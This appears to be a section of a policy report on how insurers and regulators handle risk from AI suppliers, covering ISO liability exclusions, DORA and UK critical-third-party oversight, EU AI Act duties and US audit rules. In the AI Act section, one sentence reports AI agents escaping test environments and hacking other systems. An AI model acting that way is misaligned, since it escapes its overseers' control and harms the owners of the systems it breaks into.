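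In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third removes it for injury and damage from finished products and completed work. The exclusions are optional, but Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the industry relies heavily on ISO's forms. The wording could therefore become a de facto standard, leaving the same gap in thousands of companies' policies.

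By July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but nobody knew how many had put them into policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge extra to cover the risk instead, since a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to companies that use it everywhere. No leading court case had settled how to interpret the exclusions. Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover it.

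The exclusions do not prove that insurers fear correlated losses in particular. McMullin pointed to a rising number of lawsuits and uncertainty about the technology, which would worry an insurer even if its clients' losses were independent. Fenwick, an American law firm, compares the change to the history of cyber insurance. Insurers first covered hacking without meaning to, then excluded it, and later sold separate policies for it. Those policies helped to spread multi-factor login, because many insurers required it. But an insurer that simply excludes AI has no reason to ask how a client uses it.

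### Rules that reach the supplier directly

Governments can also regulate the supplier instead of waiting for its customers to sue. The table compares four laws and two newer arrangements for auditing AI developers.

| Rule | What triggers it | What outsiders can inspect | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | A safety defect in a vehicle or part, or a breach of a federal standard | Parts, records and factories | Many recalls, including Takata's |
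| EU financial technology law (DORA) | Designation as critical to the financial sector | Documents, premises and management of technology risks | 19 suppliers designated in November 2025 |
| British critical third parties regime | Designation by the Treasury | Information about the services that matter to the financial system | Nine suppliers designated since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose AI model in the EU | Documents and the model itself | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
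| Illinois SB 315 | Being a large developer of the most advanced models | An independent auditor's annual review | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House commitments | A company's own agreement | Whatever the company and its auditor agree, subject to any later standards | Companies due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

Under US vehicle safety law, a supplier whose defective part is in several companies' cars must report the defect to NHTSA, and each car maker must report its own affected models. Each company has five working days to report after deciding that the defect exists. The car makers must then offer free repairs. NHTSA can demand records, question employees, inspect factories and impose fines, but these powers are strong only once somebody has recognised a defect. It fined Takata $70 million in 2015 and ordered it to phase out the dangerous propellant in its airbag inflators,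 more than a decade after the inflators began exploding.

### Oversight of banks' suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets European regulators examine a supplier before anything fails. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the regulators chose the first suppliers to examine. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. The regulators used these registers to see which firms depended on which suppliers, then considered how much damage each supplier's failure would do and how easily customers could replace it. Inspectors of AI models have no comparable record of which products use which model.

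The 19 designated suppliers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also lists Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. Regulators can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They cannot directly order a supplier to follow a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using that supplier.

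That last power may be hard to use against a supplier that half the banks depend on. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) also report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that European regulators may have limited control over American cloud companies, although the list includes some of these companies' European subsidiaries.

The first list included no specialist AI developers, but this may change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected DORA to extend to these developers as banks came to rely on them.

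Britain's regime is similar but leaves the choice of suppliers to the Treasury. The Treasury first designated four suppliers, which were units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It then designated five more, which were the investment company BlackRock, the financial data company Bloomberg, the software suppliers Bottomline and Broadridge, and the payments company Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a committee of members of parliament had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Google and Microsoft both sell AI models, but by mid-November the Treasury had not designated a specialist AI developer.

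Designated suppliers in Britain must assess their own compliance every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. They must also rehearse major failures and report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that regulators can make rules for these suppliers, demand information, commission expert reports and take enforcement action. Incident reports to customers could have helped with a failure like Ericsson's, which SoftBank's engineers took more than two hours to trace.

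The regulators oversee only the company's services that matter to the financial system. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that financial firms must still vet their suppliers and plan for failures, so a bank remains responsible for its own preparations even if the regulators miss a weakness at Amazon.

### What AI developers must tell licensees

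The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, its term for most foundation models, to give documentation to companies that want to build on them. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits clearly enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. Developers must also keep it up to date, which should help the companies decide when to repeat their safety tests. Free, open-weight models under a genuinely open licence are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

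A company that adapts a model usually remains a licensee under these rules. The European Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the developer of a new model if its further training used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The first cases may not concern these duties. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

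The Act does not require a developer to compensate a licensee for a fault. But a licensee that received misleading documents would have better evidence for a claim, and an honest warning might help a licensee avoid the loss.

### Who can make an AI developer submit to an audit

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf when it chooses. Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any American state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York make such developers publish their safety plans. An auditor can also check whether a developer has followed its plan, although a developer can easily comply with a weak one.

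The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before those standards are settled.

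A voluntary audit can start years before a compulsory one. But the company selects and pays the auditor, as manufacturers do under the Common Criteria, and it can withdraw without breaking a law. Neither kind of audit necessarily covers changes a licensee has made to the model.

### Whether regulation entrenches the dominant supplier

Rules that apply to suppliers may protect the largest ones from competition. A $5 million annual audit takes 1% of the revenue of a supplier that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Customers may also choose a supervised supplier because it seems safer or easier to defend to their own regulator, and more of the industry would then depend on that supplier.

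Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence for this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Shortly after the law took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer of these companies, and the market had become 17% more concentrated. Websites shared responsibility for the companies' compliance, so they could easily reduce their own risk by dropping the small ones.

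Defenders of the newer rules can reply that most of them apply only to the largest suppliers. Small cloud companies do not have to pay for oversight under DORA or the British rules, as dominant ones do. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing designated suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Their rules also forbid suppliers from presenting designation as an official endorsement. DORA makes suppliers somewhat easier to replace by requiring banks to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function.

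This reply is weaker for the AI Act because its documentation duties also apply to small commercial developers, though good documents could make it easier for licensees to compare models and switch. The financial rules are too new to show whether customers will shift to designated suppliers. European regulators could use the registers that banks already keep to check whether the 19 designated companies gain contracts faster than their unsupervised competitors.
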